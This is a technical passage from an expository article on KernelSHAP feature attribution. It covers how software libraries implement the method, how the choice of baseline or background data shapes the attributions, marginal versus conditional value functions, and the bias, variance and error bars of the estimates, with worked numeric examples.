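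The last experiment used a neural network that recognises handwritten digits. Each method chose the 20% of pixels whose removal should turn an 8 into a 3, and Lundberg and Lee measured the change in log-odds over 20 images. Methods with better estimates of the Shapley values tended to do better. KernelSHAP and LIME each used 50,000 samples per explanation. That is about 14 times the SHAP library's current default, if each of the 784 pixels counts as a feature.

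### Other implementations

Other libraries still copy or wrap SHAP's KernelExplainer, which has been in version 0.52.0 since May 2026. Seldon's Alibi library calls it directly. cuML, a library for graphics processors, has a version that follows SHAP's design and speeds up the algorithm's own calculations. A slow model or slow data transfers can limit the speedup, according to the cuML manual page, RAPIDS's *KernelExplainer*.

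Captum, a library for PyTorch models, is closer to the textbook version. According to Captum's *KernelShap*, it draws a coalition size and then a coalition of that size, as described above, and replaces missing features with a single baseline, zero by default. The function signature sets a default of 25 samples, but the text below it gives 50. With 25 coalitions, the regression has no unique solution for more than 26 features. The documentation recommends grouping inputs into a small number of features, such as patches of an image, and its example with 16 features uses 200 samples.

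In R, *kernelshap* computes exact values by default for up to eight features. With more features, it enumerates some coalitions and covers the rest with repeated rounds of paired sampling. It uses up to 200 background rows by default. The shapr package, from the Norwegian Computing Center, also enumerates some coalitions and samples the rest (*sample_coalition_table function*, 2025). It offers several ways to model how the missing features depend on the present ones, while most software treats them as independent. It also has a Python version, shaprpy (Norsk Regnesentral, 2026).

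The Python package shapiq separates the estimator from the model. Its KernelSHAP class accepts any function that assigns numbers to coalitions, so the user can choose how to handle missing features or study a game unrelated to prediction. shapiq leaves paired sampling off by default, allows custom probabilities for the coalition sizes and has no setting for a penalty. It is the easiest place to compare KernelSHAP with other estimators, because they all run on the same game with the same budget. *shapiq* (2024), the paper that introduced the package, lists fourteen estimators of Shapley values, including Covert and Lee's unbiased KernelSHAP. The package has since added LeverageSHAP, Musco and Witter's method, which uses the same regression but draws coalitions with different probabilities.

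## What stands in for a missing feature?

The regression and the sampling both use a fixed value function v. In KernelSHAP, v depends on what replaces a missing feature, and the user chooses the replacement before estimation starts. Two people can explain the same prediction of the same model, make no estimation error and still report different Shapley values because they compared the input with different references.

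### One prediction, several references

Take the model f(x₁, x₂) = x₁·x₂ and the input (2, 3), for which the output is 6.

| Reference | v(∅) | v({1}) | v({2}) | v({1, 2}) | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | (3, 3) |
| Baseline (1, 1) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 | (2, 3) |
| Background with both rows | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 6 | (2.5, 3) |
| Baseline (0.5, 0.5) | 0.25 | 1 | 1.5 | 6 | (2.625, 3.125) |

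With a baseline of (0, 0), neither feature changes the output without the other, so they split the 6 equally. With a baseline of (1, 1), the features share a total of 5. Raising x₁ from 1 to 2 adds 1 when x₂ is 1 and 3 when x₂ is 3, so feature 1 gets the average, 2. Raising x₂ from 1 to 3 adds 2 when x₁ is 1 and 4 when x₁ is 2, so feature 2 gets 3.

A background dataset with both rows gives the average of these two attributions. Merrick and Taly (2019) proved in *The Explanation Game* that the Shapley values for any background dataset are the average of the Shapley values against each row separately. The proof uses additivity, because the value function for B rows is the sum of the B single-row value functions, each divided by B.

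Averaging the rows first and using the result, (0.5, 0.5), as the baseline changes v(∅) from 0.5 to 0.25, because the product of two averages differs from the average of two products. For linear models, however, *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) points out that the average row gives the same attributions as all the rows together.

### A single baseline

With a single baseline, the Shapley values explain why the model's output for this input differs from its output for one reference input. This choice requires the least computation and is the easiest to state.

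Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The many Shapley values for model explanation*, defend replacing missing features with baseline values on theoretical grounds. Shapley's axioms concern v, so they cannot settle how to construct v from a model f. The paper therefore states the requirements in terms of f and adds two. Changing a feature's units or zero point, for example from Celsius to Fahrenheit, must not change its attribution. And if the output never falls when a feature rises, a higher value of that feature must not get a lower attribution. With these additions and some technical conditions, the Shapley value against a baseline is the only method that meets all the requirements. The theorem does not help with choosing the baseline, which is the harder problem in practice.

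Sometimes the purpose of the explanation suggests a baseline. Sundararajan and Najmi describe an applicant who has been refused a loan and wants to know what to change. If the baseline has the same age and other fixed characteristics as the applicant, those features get Shapley values of zero. The whole difference between the model's outputs for the applicant and the baseline is then attributed to features the applicant can change, such as whether they have a high school diploma.

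The same property can mislead, because a feature whose value equals the baseline's always gets zero attribution, however much the model relies on it. With the baseline (2, 0), the product model's attributions are (0, 6), although the model multiplies by x₁. Similarly, a black baseline for images gives zero attribution to black pixels, even if the model relies on them to recognise a shape.

An all-zero baseline is common, but zero often has no special meaning. Chen and colleagues show that it can produce counterintuitive attributions for height, weight and gender, where the result depends on which gender the data encode as zero. A mean baseline avoids this dependence. It also gives height and weight zero attribution for a person who is average in both, which is sensible when explaining how the person differs from the average. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) adds that tabular data rarely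 have a neutral reference point.

Accuracy tests may not settle the choice of baseline either. *OperatorSHAP* (2026) explains neural networks that predict physical fields, such as the flow of a fluid through porous ground, and compares a baseline of zero with the average of each field. The two scored about equally on faithfulness, a measure of how well attributions match the model's behaviour, but produced very different attribution maps for the same flow problem.

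### An average over a background dataset

With a background dataset, the Shapley values explain why the model's output differs from its average output over the rows of that dataset. The rows usually come from the training data, so the user doesn't have to choose a single neutral input.

*TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* (2021) shows how much the choice of baseline can change the attributions. Its model adds four features, and the input is (1, 2, 3, 4). Against a baseline of zeros, the attributions are 1, 2, 3 and 4. Against 100 random rows with values between 0 and 10, they are −3.85, −3.23, −2.34 and −0.93. The paper describes the second set as less intuitive and a poor reflection of the model. But the negative signs are correct for a comparison with those rows, because all four input values are below the rows' average of about 5 and so each lowers the sum relative to the average sum.

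A feature's attribution also depends on how common its value is. In an example from Merrick and Taly, a moving company's model recommends only applicants who are male and good at lifting. Among past applicants, 90% are male and 50% are good lifters, all of them men. For an applicant with both characteristics, KernelSHAP's value function gives 0.05 to being male and 0.45 to lifting, although the model requires both equally. Most background rows are already male, so replacing the applicant's sex with a value from one of them rarely changes the model's output.

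Sundararajan and Najmi regard such inequality as a violation of symmetry. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) disagree in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, arguing that a feature value close to its average should get little credit for an output far from the average. This is fair if the goal is to explain an output relative to a background dataset, but 0.05 is misleadingly small for an auditor who wants to know whether the model depends on sex.

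Positive and negative attributions can also cancel when averaged over rows. Merrick and Taly explained a prediction of 210 bicycle rentals in one hour and found an average attribution of only 3 for the hour of the day. Yet in more than 60% of the comparisons with single rows, the hour had the largest attribution of any feature, sometimes positive and sometimes negative. They therefore recommend looking at the spread over rows before trusting the mean.

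They also suggest grouping the rows by the attributions they produce. For one person with a surprisingly low predicted chance of a high income, capital gains had an average attribution of −0.03. When that person was compared with only one group, containing 4.4% of the rows, the attribution was −0.70. The overall average almost hid how much capital gains mattered in that comparison.

### A chosen comparison group

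Restricting the background to a comparison group narrows the question to why this applicant scored differently from the people who were accepted. Merrick and Taly draw on psychology research that holds that people explain a surprising outcome by contrasting it with a normal one. To explain a student's B+, they suggest comparing the work with submissions that got an A−, the next grade up, instead of with the whole class.

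One test compared two reference sets for a loan model that rejected a borrower with a high income and a risk score of 0.28. The average score was 0.14 over all applications and 0.05 over accepted ones. With all applications as the reference, credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio each got an attribution of 0.00. With accepted applications, they got 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03. The number of recently opened accounts was the largest factor in both cases, at 0.10 and 0.11. The 95% confidence intervals were at most ±0.0007, so these small differences are not sampling noise.

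The choice of stand-in matters in practice because lenders in some countries must give reasons for a refusal. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) compares an applicant with observed applicants who passed. It groups the features into six blocks, so 64 model calls per reference applicant give exact Shapley values. The attributions add up exactly to the applicant's score disadvantage, but the paper stresses that this does not show the reference group is appropriate. Recalibrating the model can change who belongs to the group.

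The choice of comparison group also needs a sound reason. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) compares candidates with a member of the advantaged group instead of the average candidate. This suits the question of whether the candidate would have scored differently as a member of that group. The paper also argues that a mean baseline could indicate bias in a decision that used no protected information. This argument fails because replacing a feature that the model ignores never changes the output, so the two baselines give different results only when the model uses the feature.

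A selectively chosen background can hide a feature's influence. This is easier to detect if the analyst discloses the rule for selecting rows, their number and weights, any random seed, and whether the background was fixed before the analyst saw the explanations. Reporting the average output v(∅) also helps, since a large gap between it and the average over the whole dataset shows that the background rows are unusual. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for reporting attributions, on the grounds that no attribution method is free of assumptions. The best check is for an auditor with access to the model to repeat the calculation with a different background.

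### Should the background depend on the features that are present?

KernelSHAP draws replacement values independently of the present features' values, so v(S) is a marginal expectation ("marginal" here is unrelated to marginal contributions). The alternative is a conditional expectation, which accounts for dependence between features by averaging the output only over cases that match the input in the present features. The two are equal if the features are independent.

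Janzing and colleagues illustrate the difference with a model that returns x₁ and ignores x₂. The two features are always equal, and each is 0 or 1 with equal probability. For the input (1, 1), the two value functions are as follows.

| Value function | v(∅) | v({1}) | v({2}) | v({1, 2}) | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | (1/2, 0) |
| Conditional | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | (1/4, 1/4) |

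With conditional expectations, knowing x₂ reveals x₁, so x₂ gets half the credit even though the model ignores it. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with these expectations but approximated them with marginal ones by assuming that features are independent. Janzing and colleagues argue that the marginal version is the correct definition.

They distinguish a person's real characteristics from the numbers that enter the model. The characteristics may influence each other, but anyone can set one model input without changing the others. This intervention leaves the distribution of the remaining inputs unchanged, so the expected output is exactly the marginal expectation. The argument concerns only how inputs produce the output, so it requires no knowledge of what causes what in the outside world.

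The paper's experiments add less. They compare the two versions on linear models and treat the coefficient times the feature's difference from its mean as the correct answer. For a linear model, that product is the marginal Shapley value, so the marginal version is correct by definition in this test.

The strongest objection to marginal expectations is that they evaluate the model on unrealistic inputs. If age is present and work experience is missing, a 19-year-old may receive 30 years of experience from a background row. The training data contains nothing like this, so the model's output there may be arbitrary. *InstaSHAP* (2025) makes a related criticism, citing evidence that baseline and marginal methods put too much emphasis on the algebra of the model and too little on the statistical structure of the data.

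KernelSHAP reduces the problem somewhat by taking all missing features from the same row, so their values are consistent with each other. In the product example with rows (0, 0) and (1, 1), drawing each feature independently would lower v(∅) from 0.5 to 0.25. If a model has one column per occupation, masking the columns separately can also create impossible inputs, such as a person with two occupations or none, so it is better to mask them together as a single feature.

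Conditional expectations also have serious problems. The conditional distribution is typically unknown and has to be approximated. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional version as standard in the field and treats this approximation as the central task. Estimating the distribution only from exact matches in the data fails badly. If each of an input's feature values is unique in the dataset, any one of them identifies the input, and Sundararajan and Najmi show that all features then get equal attributions. They trained a linear model on ten features of diabetes patients, and it used only three, but the conditional version also gave nonzero attributions to the other seven. A tiny amount of noise in the data made all ten attributions equal. Smoothing over similar patients helps, but the result then depends on how much the analyst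 smooths.

The marginal version is the better choice for finding out how a model uses its inputs, because it gives zero to any input the model ignores. The conditional version is suited to measuring the information each feature carries about the prediction, directly or through other features. KernelSHAP's regression can use either value function, but estimating the conditional one requires an additional model of the data.

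### Two errors that need different remedies

KernelSHAP estimates usually have two sources of sampling error, the coalitions that KernelSHAP draws and the background rows that the user draws from a larger dataset. A larger budget m reduces the error from the coalitions, which disappears once the regression includes all of them. The estimate is then exact for the B background rows in use, but it may still be wrong for the full dataset. Only more rows, or more representative ones, can reduce this second error.

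The second error appears on its own in the product model. Suppose half the dataset's rows are (0, 0) and half are (1, 1), and the user draws B of them at random. Both coalitions between the empty and the full one can be evaluated, so there is no error from sampling coalitions. The estimated attribution of feature 1 is 3 minus the share of (1, 1) rows in the draw. The correct value is 2.5, and the estimate's standard deviation is 0.5/√B, which is 0.5 for one row, 0.1 for 25 rows and 0.05 for 100. Halving the error takes four times as many rows and therefore four times as many model calls. Feature 2 has no error, because its attribution is 3 with either row as the background.

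The attributions for TrustyAI's four-feature sum contain the same kind of error. They would be −4, −3, −2 and −1 against the whole uniform distribution, but using 100 random rows produced errors of up to 0.34.

The averaging result also gives a confidence interval. Merrick and Taly compute the attributions against each row, take their standard deviation over the rows, divide it by √B and multiply by 1.96 to get the margin on either side of the mean. For the bicycle prediction, 100 rows gave the hour of the day an attribution of −10, with a 95% interval from −36 to 15, which did not establish the sign. With the full test set, the interval was 0.0 to 5.1.

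KernelSHAP already makes all the model calls this interval needs. An implementation only has to keep the outputs for each row and solve the regression once per row, instead of averaging the outputs first. But if all rows share the same sampled coalitions, the interval covers only the error from the background.

None of this applies to a reference the user chose for its own sake, such as a single baseline or the complete list of accepted applicants. The user wants a comparison with exactly those rows, so there is no larger dataset for them to misrepresent.

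### How stable are explanations with 100 rows?

Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022) ran an early test of background size in *An Empirical Study of the Effect of Background Data Size*. They trained a small neural network to predict deaths in intensive care, using 31,442 of 44,918 admissions, and explained its predictions for the rest. For each background size from 100 to 1,000 rows, they drew 100 random backgrounds and compared the explanations. They used DeepExplainer, a SHAP method for neural networks, instead of KernelSHAP. Because DeepExplainer does not sample coalitions, the study isolates the effect of the background fairly well.

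| Measure | 100 rows | 500 rows | 1,000 rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of attributions to age | 153.31 | 22.16 | 11.21 |
| Variance of attributions to systolic blood pressure | 271.31 | 44.27 | 24.13 |
| Agreement on the order of features | 0.432 | 0.557 | 0.644 |
| Agreement on which quarter of the ranking features fall in | 0.868 | 0.904 | 0.924 |

The variances are sums over all the explained admissions, and both agreement scores equal 1 for identical rankings. Increasing the number of rows from 100 to 1,000 reduced the variance by a factor of between 5 and 23, depending on the feature; the expected factor under random sampling is ten. The features' rough positions were fairly stable with 100 rows, but their exact order was still unstable with 1,000. The most and least important features kept their places better than those in the middle. Yuan and colleagues tested only one dataset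 and one network, and they did not determine the best number of rows.

A study of radiotherapy for breast cancer, *Lightweight structure-aware explanations for rule-based models*, used backgrounds of just 30 cases. The attribute rankings from two random backgrounds had an average correlation of 0.592. Their lists of the ten most important attributes had a Jaccard index (shared items divided by distinct items) of 0.433, which means they shared about six attributes.

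Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence on KernelSHAP in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*. They drew five random backgrounds of 100 rows for each of four datasets and several kinds of model. One dataset, Give Me Some Credit, has 45,000 borrowers and ten features. The budget of 1,024 was enough to cover every coalition of ten features, so the differences between runs come from the background.

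For a transformer network on the credit data, two runs ranked different features first in 42.9% of comparisons. The same kind of network was much more stable on two smaller datasets, where the feature that led on average over the five runs came first in 96–97% of individual runs, compared with 70.2% on the credit data. The attributions themselves changed little, with distances below the paper's threshold for substantial disagreement in nearly all comparisons. The rankings probably changed because several features had similar attributions. So 100 rows may be enough for a user who needs the attribution values, but not for one who needs to name the main reason for a decision.

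### Smaller backgrounds that represent more data

According to the SHAP documentation, the background can be the whole training set for small problems. For larger ones, the documentation suggests a single reference value or a k-means summary. K-means divides the rows into clusters and represents each by its centre. The library rounds every coordinate of a centre to the nearest value in the data, and KernelSHAP weights the centres by cluster size.

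Using a summary as the background compares the input with a few typical profiles. These profiles need not be real rows, and a nonlinear model's average output over them can differ from its average over the data they summarise. The baseline (0.5, 0.5) in the first table is the centre of a single cluster before rounding, and it gives (2.625, 3.125) instead of (2.5, 3). Evaluating more coalitions would not remove this difference.

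Hwang and colleagues compared the attributions from each background with those from the full training set. K-means attributions varied little from run to run, but on the credit data they were about three to eight times as far from the full-data result as those from random rows. For a decision tree, they also counted how often the top three features differed by more than two randomly perturbed copies of one ranking typically would. This happened in 89% of comparisons for k-means and 6% for random rows. Stable k-means results therefore don't indicate that the attributions match those from the full dataset.

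A better summary would keep real rows, chosen so that averages over them stay close to averages over all the data. Baniecki, Casalicchio and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient and Accurate Explanation Estimation with Distribution Compression*, do this with kernel thinning, an algorithm that looks for a subset with a small maximum mean discrepancy from the full dataset. This discrepancy is the largest difference, across a class of smooth functions, between a function's average over the subset and its average over the full dataset. They proved that, for smoothed versions of the two datasets, the error in any v(S) is at most this discrepancy times a bound on the size of the model's output. This is a worst-case limit, so it is a poor guide to the typical error.

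In the experiments, the number of rows in a background was roughly the square root of the number in the full dataset. Compared with random sampling, thinning reduced KernelSHAP's mean absolute error by 38–40% on four datasets, one on criminal recidivism, two on credit and one synthetic. Across several explanation methods, thinning often matched the error of random sampling while using a half to a third as many rows. Selecting 128 rows from 20,000 took less than a second, which is negligible compared with the time the model calls take. Clustering did not consistently represent the data better than random sampling.

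Hwang and colleagues found a smaller benefit with backgrounds of 100 rows. On Give Me Some Credit, a dataset Baniecki and colleagues also used, average distances from the full-data result were 0.006–0.009 with thinned backgrounds and 0.006–0.010 with random rows. For the transformer network, thinning lowered disagreement about the most important feature from 42.9% to 32.0% of comparisons. For the decision tree, thinning did worse than random rows on the top three features, exceeding the threshold in 16% of comparisons instead of 6%. The two studies used different models and measures, which may explain part of the difference between their results.

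*EMS Coreset* (2026) compresses the training data into 64 weighted points, and the attributions against each point count in proportion to its weight. The benefit varies between models, so users should compare any compressed background with the full dataset on a few predictions before relying on it.

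## Is KernelSHAP biased, and how much does it vary from run to run?

Once the user chooses a background, the value function v is fixed, and the remaining error in textbook KernelSHAP comes from which coalitions it samples. The variance of the estimates measures how far they scatter around their average. The bias is the difference between that average and the true Shapley values. The expected squared error is the variance plus the squared bias.

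### Two estimators from the same draws

KernelSHAP solves the sampled regression exactly. Its closed-form estimate β̂, given earlier, combines the inverse of the sampled matrix Â with the sampled vector b̂. Both Â and b̂ depend on the draws, and each is correct on average. But the average of an inverse is generally not the inverse of the average, and the average of a product is generally not the product of the averages, so the bias of β̂ is hard to derive.

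Covert and Lee noticed that half of the problem is avoidable. The matrix Â estimates a matrix A whose entries are the probabilities that a draw contains both i and j. These depend only on the sampling distribution, so one can compute them without running the model. Only the vector depends on v. Their alternative, unbiased KernelSHAP, therefore keeps the form of the earlier solution but uses the exact matrix and estimates the vector alone:

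β̃ = ũ + w̃ · (Δ − Σũᵢ) / Σw̃ᵢ, where ũ = A⁻¹b̃ and w̃ = A⁻¹**1**

Here **1** is the vector of ones, and b̃ᵢ is the sum of v(S) over the draws that contain i, divided by m, minus v(∅)/2. The diagonal entries of A are all 1/2, because a coalition and its complement are equally likely. The other entries all equal 1/2 − 1/(2H), where H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n − 1). With so regular a matrix, the formula simplifies in the same way as the exact regression did:

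β̃ᵢ = Δ/n + 2H · ( b̃ᵢ − the average of b̃₁, …, b̃ₙ )

An earlier example used the four draws {1}, {3}, {1, 2} and {1, 2} from the three-feature game, with values 6, 0, 15 and 15. KernelSHAP's estimate was (6, 10, 2), and the true values are (10, 7, 1). Unbiased KernelSHAP gives (16.5, 12, −10.5) from the same draws, which also sums to 18 but is much further from the true values.

### Is the bias real?

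Both estimators are consistent, meaning they converge to the Shapley values as m grows. By the law of large numbers, Â approaches A, and b̂ and b̃ approach the vector in the exact regression. Unbiased KernelSHAP also equals the Shapley values on average for every m, because β̃ is a linear function of b̃, whose expected value is the exact vector.

Covert and Lee left open whether the original estimator is unbiased. Mayer and Wüthrich (2025), in *Shapley Values*, answered that it cannot be unbiased in the strict sense. Whatever the budget, the draws may leave the regression without a unique solution, for example because they are all the same coalition. The estimate is undefined in those cases, so its expected value is undefined too.

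That answer is correct but rather technical, since such samples are extremely rare at ordinary budgets. A more useful question is whether KernelSHAP is right on average over the samples that do have a unique solution. With three features, it is. When two coalitions are drawn in the three-feature game, 12 of the 15 possible pairs of distinct coalitions give a unique solution, and the average of those 12 estimates is exactly the Shapley values, (10, 7, 1).

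With four features, a small bias appears. Raising the value of one two-feature coalition by 1 should raise the Shapley value of each of its two members by 1/12, or 0.083. The average estimate over all samples of three draws that have a unique solution, weighted by their probabilities, rises by only 11/140, or 0.079. On average, KernelSHAP here gives coalitions of two slightly too little weight relative to coalitions of one or three. The bias is only about 6% of the coalition's effect, even though three draws is the smallest possible sample.

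### Why the exact matrix makes the estimate worse

Replacing the estimated matrix with the exact one usually makes the estimates much worse, and an additive game shows why. Suppose that v(S) is the sum of the values of the features in S, which are 10 for feature 1, 7 for feature 2 and 1 for feature 3. The four draws above then have the values 10, 1, 17 and 17. KernelSHAP returns exactly (10, 7, 1), because these are the only coefficients with which an additive function fits every draw without error. Unbiased KernelSHAP, which uses the exact matrix, returns (19.25, 11.75, −13) from the same draws.

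Feature 1 appears in three of the four draws, although the expected number is two. This makes both b̂₁ and the first row of Â too large, and the two errors cancel when KernelSHAP solves the regression. Unbiased KernelSHAP uses the exact matrix, so the error in b̃₁ does not cancel, and a feature that happens to be drawn often appears to contribute more than it does. In an additive game, KernelSHAP is exact as soon as the draws determine a unique solution, while unbiased KernelSHAP still has an error that shrinks only as m grows.

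Most games are not additive, but the same cancellation removes the additive part of v from KernelSHAP's error. This leaves only the error of the additive fit, e(S), which is v(S) − v(∅) minus the sum of the Shapley values of the features in S. Witter, Liu and Musco (2025) write in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* that the variance of estimators that only reweight the sampled values depends on v(S)², while the variance of regression methods depends on the squared distance between v(S) and the fitted function.

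For these two estimators, the formulas are short. The expected squared error of unbiased KernelSHAP, summed over the features, is exactly

(1/m) · [ 2H · Σ over sizes s of (average of v(S)² at size s) − Σ over i of (φᵢ − Δ/n)² ]

with s running from 1 to n − 1. For KernelSHAP, it is approximately

(1/m) · 2H · Σ over sizes s of (average of e(S)² at size s)

In the three-feature game, which has an unusually poor additive fit, these are 273/m and 87/m, so the unbiased version needs about three times as many draws. In the additive game, they are 582/m and zero.

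The error of unbiased KernelSHAP also depends on the overall level of the output. If we add 100 to every value in the three-feature game, including v(∅), the Shapley values and KernelSHAP's error stay the same. The error of the unbiased version rises from 273/m to about 66,900/m, because its formula uses v(S) instead of the change from v(∅). Subtracting v(∅) from all the values first fixes this without introducing a bias. *Adalina* (2026) restates a more general formula for unbiased KernelSHAP that allows subtracting any constant λ for each feature in the coalition. A well-chosen λ can reduce the variance, but it has to be the same for every feature.

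Unbiased KernelSHAP can be more accurate than KernelSHAP when an additive function describes v poorly. If the output is zero unless all features are present, every sampled coalition has value zero, and the unbiased version returns the correct equal split each time. KernelSHAP fits an additive function, which cannot match v on every coalition, so its estimate depends on which coalitions it sampled. With three features and the samples {1} and {2}, it assigns the entire output to feature 3.

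An estimator can have low variance without being biased. Witter and colleagues fit a function to some of the draws and compute its Shapley values exactly. They then use the other draws to estimate the Shapley values of the difference between the original function and the fitted one. The resulting estimate is unbiased, and its variance depends on how good the fit is. A later section covers this method.

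### The experiments

Covert and Lee first explained one prediction from the census income data 250 times with each estimator and split the squared error into variance and squared bias. Variance made up nearly all of the error for both estimators, and KernelSHAP's was much lower. They then repeated the comparison for 100 predictions on each of three datasets, with 100 runs per prediction and 256 draws per run:

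| Dataset | Unbiased: squared bias | Unbiased: variance | KernelSHAP: squared bias | KernelSHAP: variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 0.0002 | 0.0208 | 0.0000 | 0.0007 |
| Bank marketing | 0.0001 | 0.0125 | 0.0000 | 0.0006 |
| German credit | 0.0026 | 0.2561 | 0.0000 | 0.0002 |

Only the unbiased estimator appears biased, and this is due to the limited number of runs. An average over 100 runs still has a hundredth of the variance of a single run, and a hundredth of 0.2561 is 0.0026. The other two rows match in the same way.

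The results for KernelSHAP are good evidence that its bias hardly matters, although rounding hides the bias's exact size. A squared bias that rounds to 0.0000 is below 0.00005, which is less than a tenth of the variance on the census and bank data. On German credit, the variance is so low that the squared bias could be up to a third of it.

Most of the unbiased version's very high variance on German credit probably comes from the level of the output, a constant that one could have subtracted. The dataset has 20 features, and 70% of its borrowers are good risks. If v(S) were 0.7 for every coalition, all the Shapley values would be zero, yet the formula above would give a variance of 0.258 with 256 draws, almost exactly what Covert and Lee measured.

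They also compared how many draws each estimator needs to reach the same expected squared error. The figures are multiples of the number of draws needed by the fastest method, KernelSHAP with paired sampling, which also evaluates each coalition's complement.

| Dataset | Unbiased KernelSHAP | KernelSHAP | Ratio of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 380.63 | 12.74 | 30 |
| Bank marketing | 176.45 | 7.41 | 24 |
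| German credit | 17,437.44 | 13.74 | 1,269 |
| Breast cancer subtypes | 90.40 | 2.49 | 36 |

These ratios come from variances measured over 100 runs of 2,048 draws, assuming that the bias is negligible and the variance falls as 1/m. They cover boosted-tree models on three of the datasets and logistic regression on 100 genes for breast cancer. The ratio is at least 24 on every dataset, which is too large for the choice of models to explain. Covert and Lee recommend the original estimator in practice, and the unbiased one is useful mainly because it is easier to analyse.

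### The distribution of the error

The variance of unbiased KernelSHAP is exactly proportional to 1/m, since b̃ is an average over m independent draws plus a constant. By the central limit theorem, √m · (β̃ − φ) approaches a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance matrix C · Cov(Z·v(Z)) · C, where C = 2H · (I − J/n) and Z is the drawn coalition written as a vector of zeros and ones.

Covert and Lee could not prove a similar result for the original estimator. They found that its measured variance times m stayed roughly constant as m grew, so they assumed that the variance falls as 1/m. Mayer and Wüthrich later proved that √m · (β̂ − φ) also approaches a normal distribution, and gave its covariance matrix. The approximate error formula for KernelSHAP above is the sum of the n variances in that limit.

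They tested the result on a four-feature game, with 1,000 repeats at each of five sample sizes. The predicted standard deviations were already accurate at the smallest size, 256 draws. But four features have only 14 coalitions besides the empty and full ones, so 256 draws cover each of them many times. In practice, the budget is usually a tiny fraction of the 2ⁿ coalitions, and a result that holds in the limit of large m might not apply there.

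Liu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint*, address this problem. They write the error of many estimators in one form:

error = average over the m draws of ψ(S) + remainder

The term ψ(S) has mean zero. For feature i, it is

ψᵢ(S) = γᵢ(S) · ( v(S) − h(S) ) + φᵢ(h) − φᵢ(v)

where γᵢ(S) is the coefficient of v(S) in Shapley's formula divided by the probability of drawing S, and φᵢ(h) and φᵢ(v) are the Shapley values of h and v. The function h is a surrogate, an approximation of v that each estimator uses, whether or not anyone chose it deliberately. Unbiased KernelSHAP has the surrogate h = 0 and no remainder. KernelSHAP's surrogate is the best additive fit to v, which the regression supplies automatically. The leading part of the expected squared error is V/m, where V is the variance of ψ summed over the features,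 so estimators differ to first order only in their surrogates and in how they draw coalitions.

The expansion gives a general reason for the two formulas above, and the analysis also bounds the remainder at realistic budgets. For KernelSHAP, the remainder becomes negligible once m is of the order of n·log⁴n, provided that v is bounded and V grows in proportion to n. This is far below 2ⁿ for large n, but the bound has unspecified constants, so it does not translate into a number of evaluations for a given model. It also applies to a version of the regression with a small ridge penalty, which keeps the solution unique for every sample. (Finite-sample guarantees for the estimates themselves come later.)

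The bound also limits the bias. Because ψ has mean zero, any bias must come from the remainder, and the bound on the remainder's average square falls roughly as 1/m². The variance falls only as 1/m, so a larger budget shrinks the limit on the squared bias faster than it shrinks the variance. This is consistent with the small biases that Covert and Lee measured.

### Error bars without extra model calls

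A single KernelSHAP estimate comes with no measure of its accuracy, but Covert and Lee's method can estimate its variance from the same draws. The method divides the draws into groups and runs KernelSHAP separately on each. The variance between the group estimates, multiplied by the group size and divided by the total number of draws, m, approximates the variance of the full estimate. For example, suppose 2,000 draws form 20 groups of 100 and a feature's estimates have a standard deviation of 0.05 across the groups. The standard deviation of the full estimate is then about 0.05 · √(100/2,000), or 0.011, and a 95% interval extends 0.022 to either side. The only extra computation is 20 small regressions.

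Each group must be large enough for a stable regression, and there must be enough groups to estimate a variance. A modest budget may not allow both. *Stabilizing Estimates of Shapley Values with Control Variates* (2023) used 20 groups with a budget of 1,000 coalitions, on datasets with about 20 features on average. Goldwasser and Hooker could not get the method to work reliably and occasionally got highly erroneous variances.

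They had more success with the bootstrap, which resamples m coalitions with replacement from those already evaluated, solves the regression again and repeats this many times. The spread of the results estimates the variance, and each regression uses the full sample size. They also tried a least-squares formula that needs no resampling, which gave about the same answers. However, that formula counts only the noise in each v(S), which in their experiments came from averaging over just ten random points per coalition. They argue that the choice of coalitions adds little variance because KernelSHAP's bias is small, but an estimator with little bias can still vary from sample to sample. If v(S) has no noise, as with a fixed background, the formula gives a variance of zero for any sample of coalitions.

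Mayer and Wüthrich's covariance matrix leads to another inexpensive method. With the exact matrix A, the variance of feature i's estimate is approximately

(2H/m)² · Σ over draws of e(S)² · ( 1[i ∈ S] − s/n )²

where 1[i ∈ S] is 1 if S contains i and 0 otherwise, and e(S) is now the error of the fitted regression on that draw. The fit makes these errors too small when m is not much larger than n, so the formula is too optimistic for small budgets.

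All of these intervals assume independent draws. The SHAP library instead enumerates some coalitions, which contribute no sampling error, so treating them as random draws tends to make the intervals too wide. *Approximate Shapley value estimation using sampling without replacement and variance estimation* (2026) proposes versions of the bootstrap for sampling without replacement, where the uncertainty should vanish once the sample includes every coalition. A simpler option is to run the library several times with different random seeds and the same background, though this requires new model calls. None of these methods measures the error from the choice of background rows.

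The ranking of features can change between runs even when their estimated values are stable. Goldwasser and Hooker explained each of 40 predictions of a neural network on the German credit data 50 times, using 1,000 coalitions per run. Between two runs, the features' ranks changed by about 60 places in total, or around three places per feature. Only part of this change came from the choice of coalitions, because the estimates of v(S) were also noisy.

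Comparing two features requires the variance of the difference between their estimates, which depends on the covariance of those estimates. KernelSHAP's estimates always sum to Δ, so their errors sum to zero and are negatively correlated on average. If all features have equal variances and covariances, the variance of a difference is n/(n − 1) times what it would be for independent estimates, or 11% larger with ten features. *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (Goldwasser and Hooker, 2024) develops tests of whether the top features are in the correct order, with a chosen limit on the probability of error. The tests assume independent estimates, but they remained valid and were somewhat conservative in the paper's experiments.

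## Why does evaluating each coalition with its complement help?

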